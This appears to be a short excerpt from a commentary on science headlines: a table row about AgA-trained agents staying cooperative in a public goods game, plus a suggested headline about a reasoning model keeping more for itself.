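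| AgA achieves stable cooperation between self-interested agents. | Two agents trained partly on the group's gradient stayed near full contribution in a public goods game. Either could still have raised its own payoff from 1.5 to 1.75 by contributing nothing. |

A headline can't include most of this, but "Reasoning Makes an AI Model Keep More for Itself" is as short as ScienceBlog's and doesn't suggest that the model failed at teamwork.
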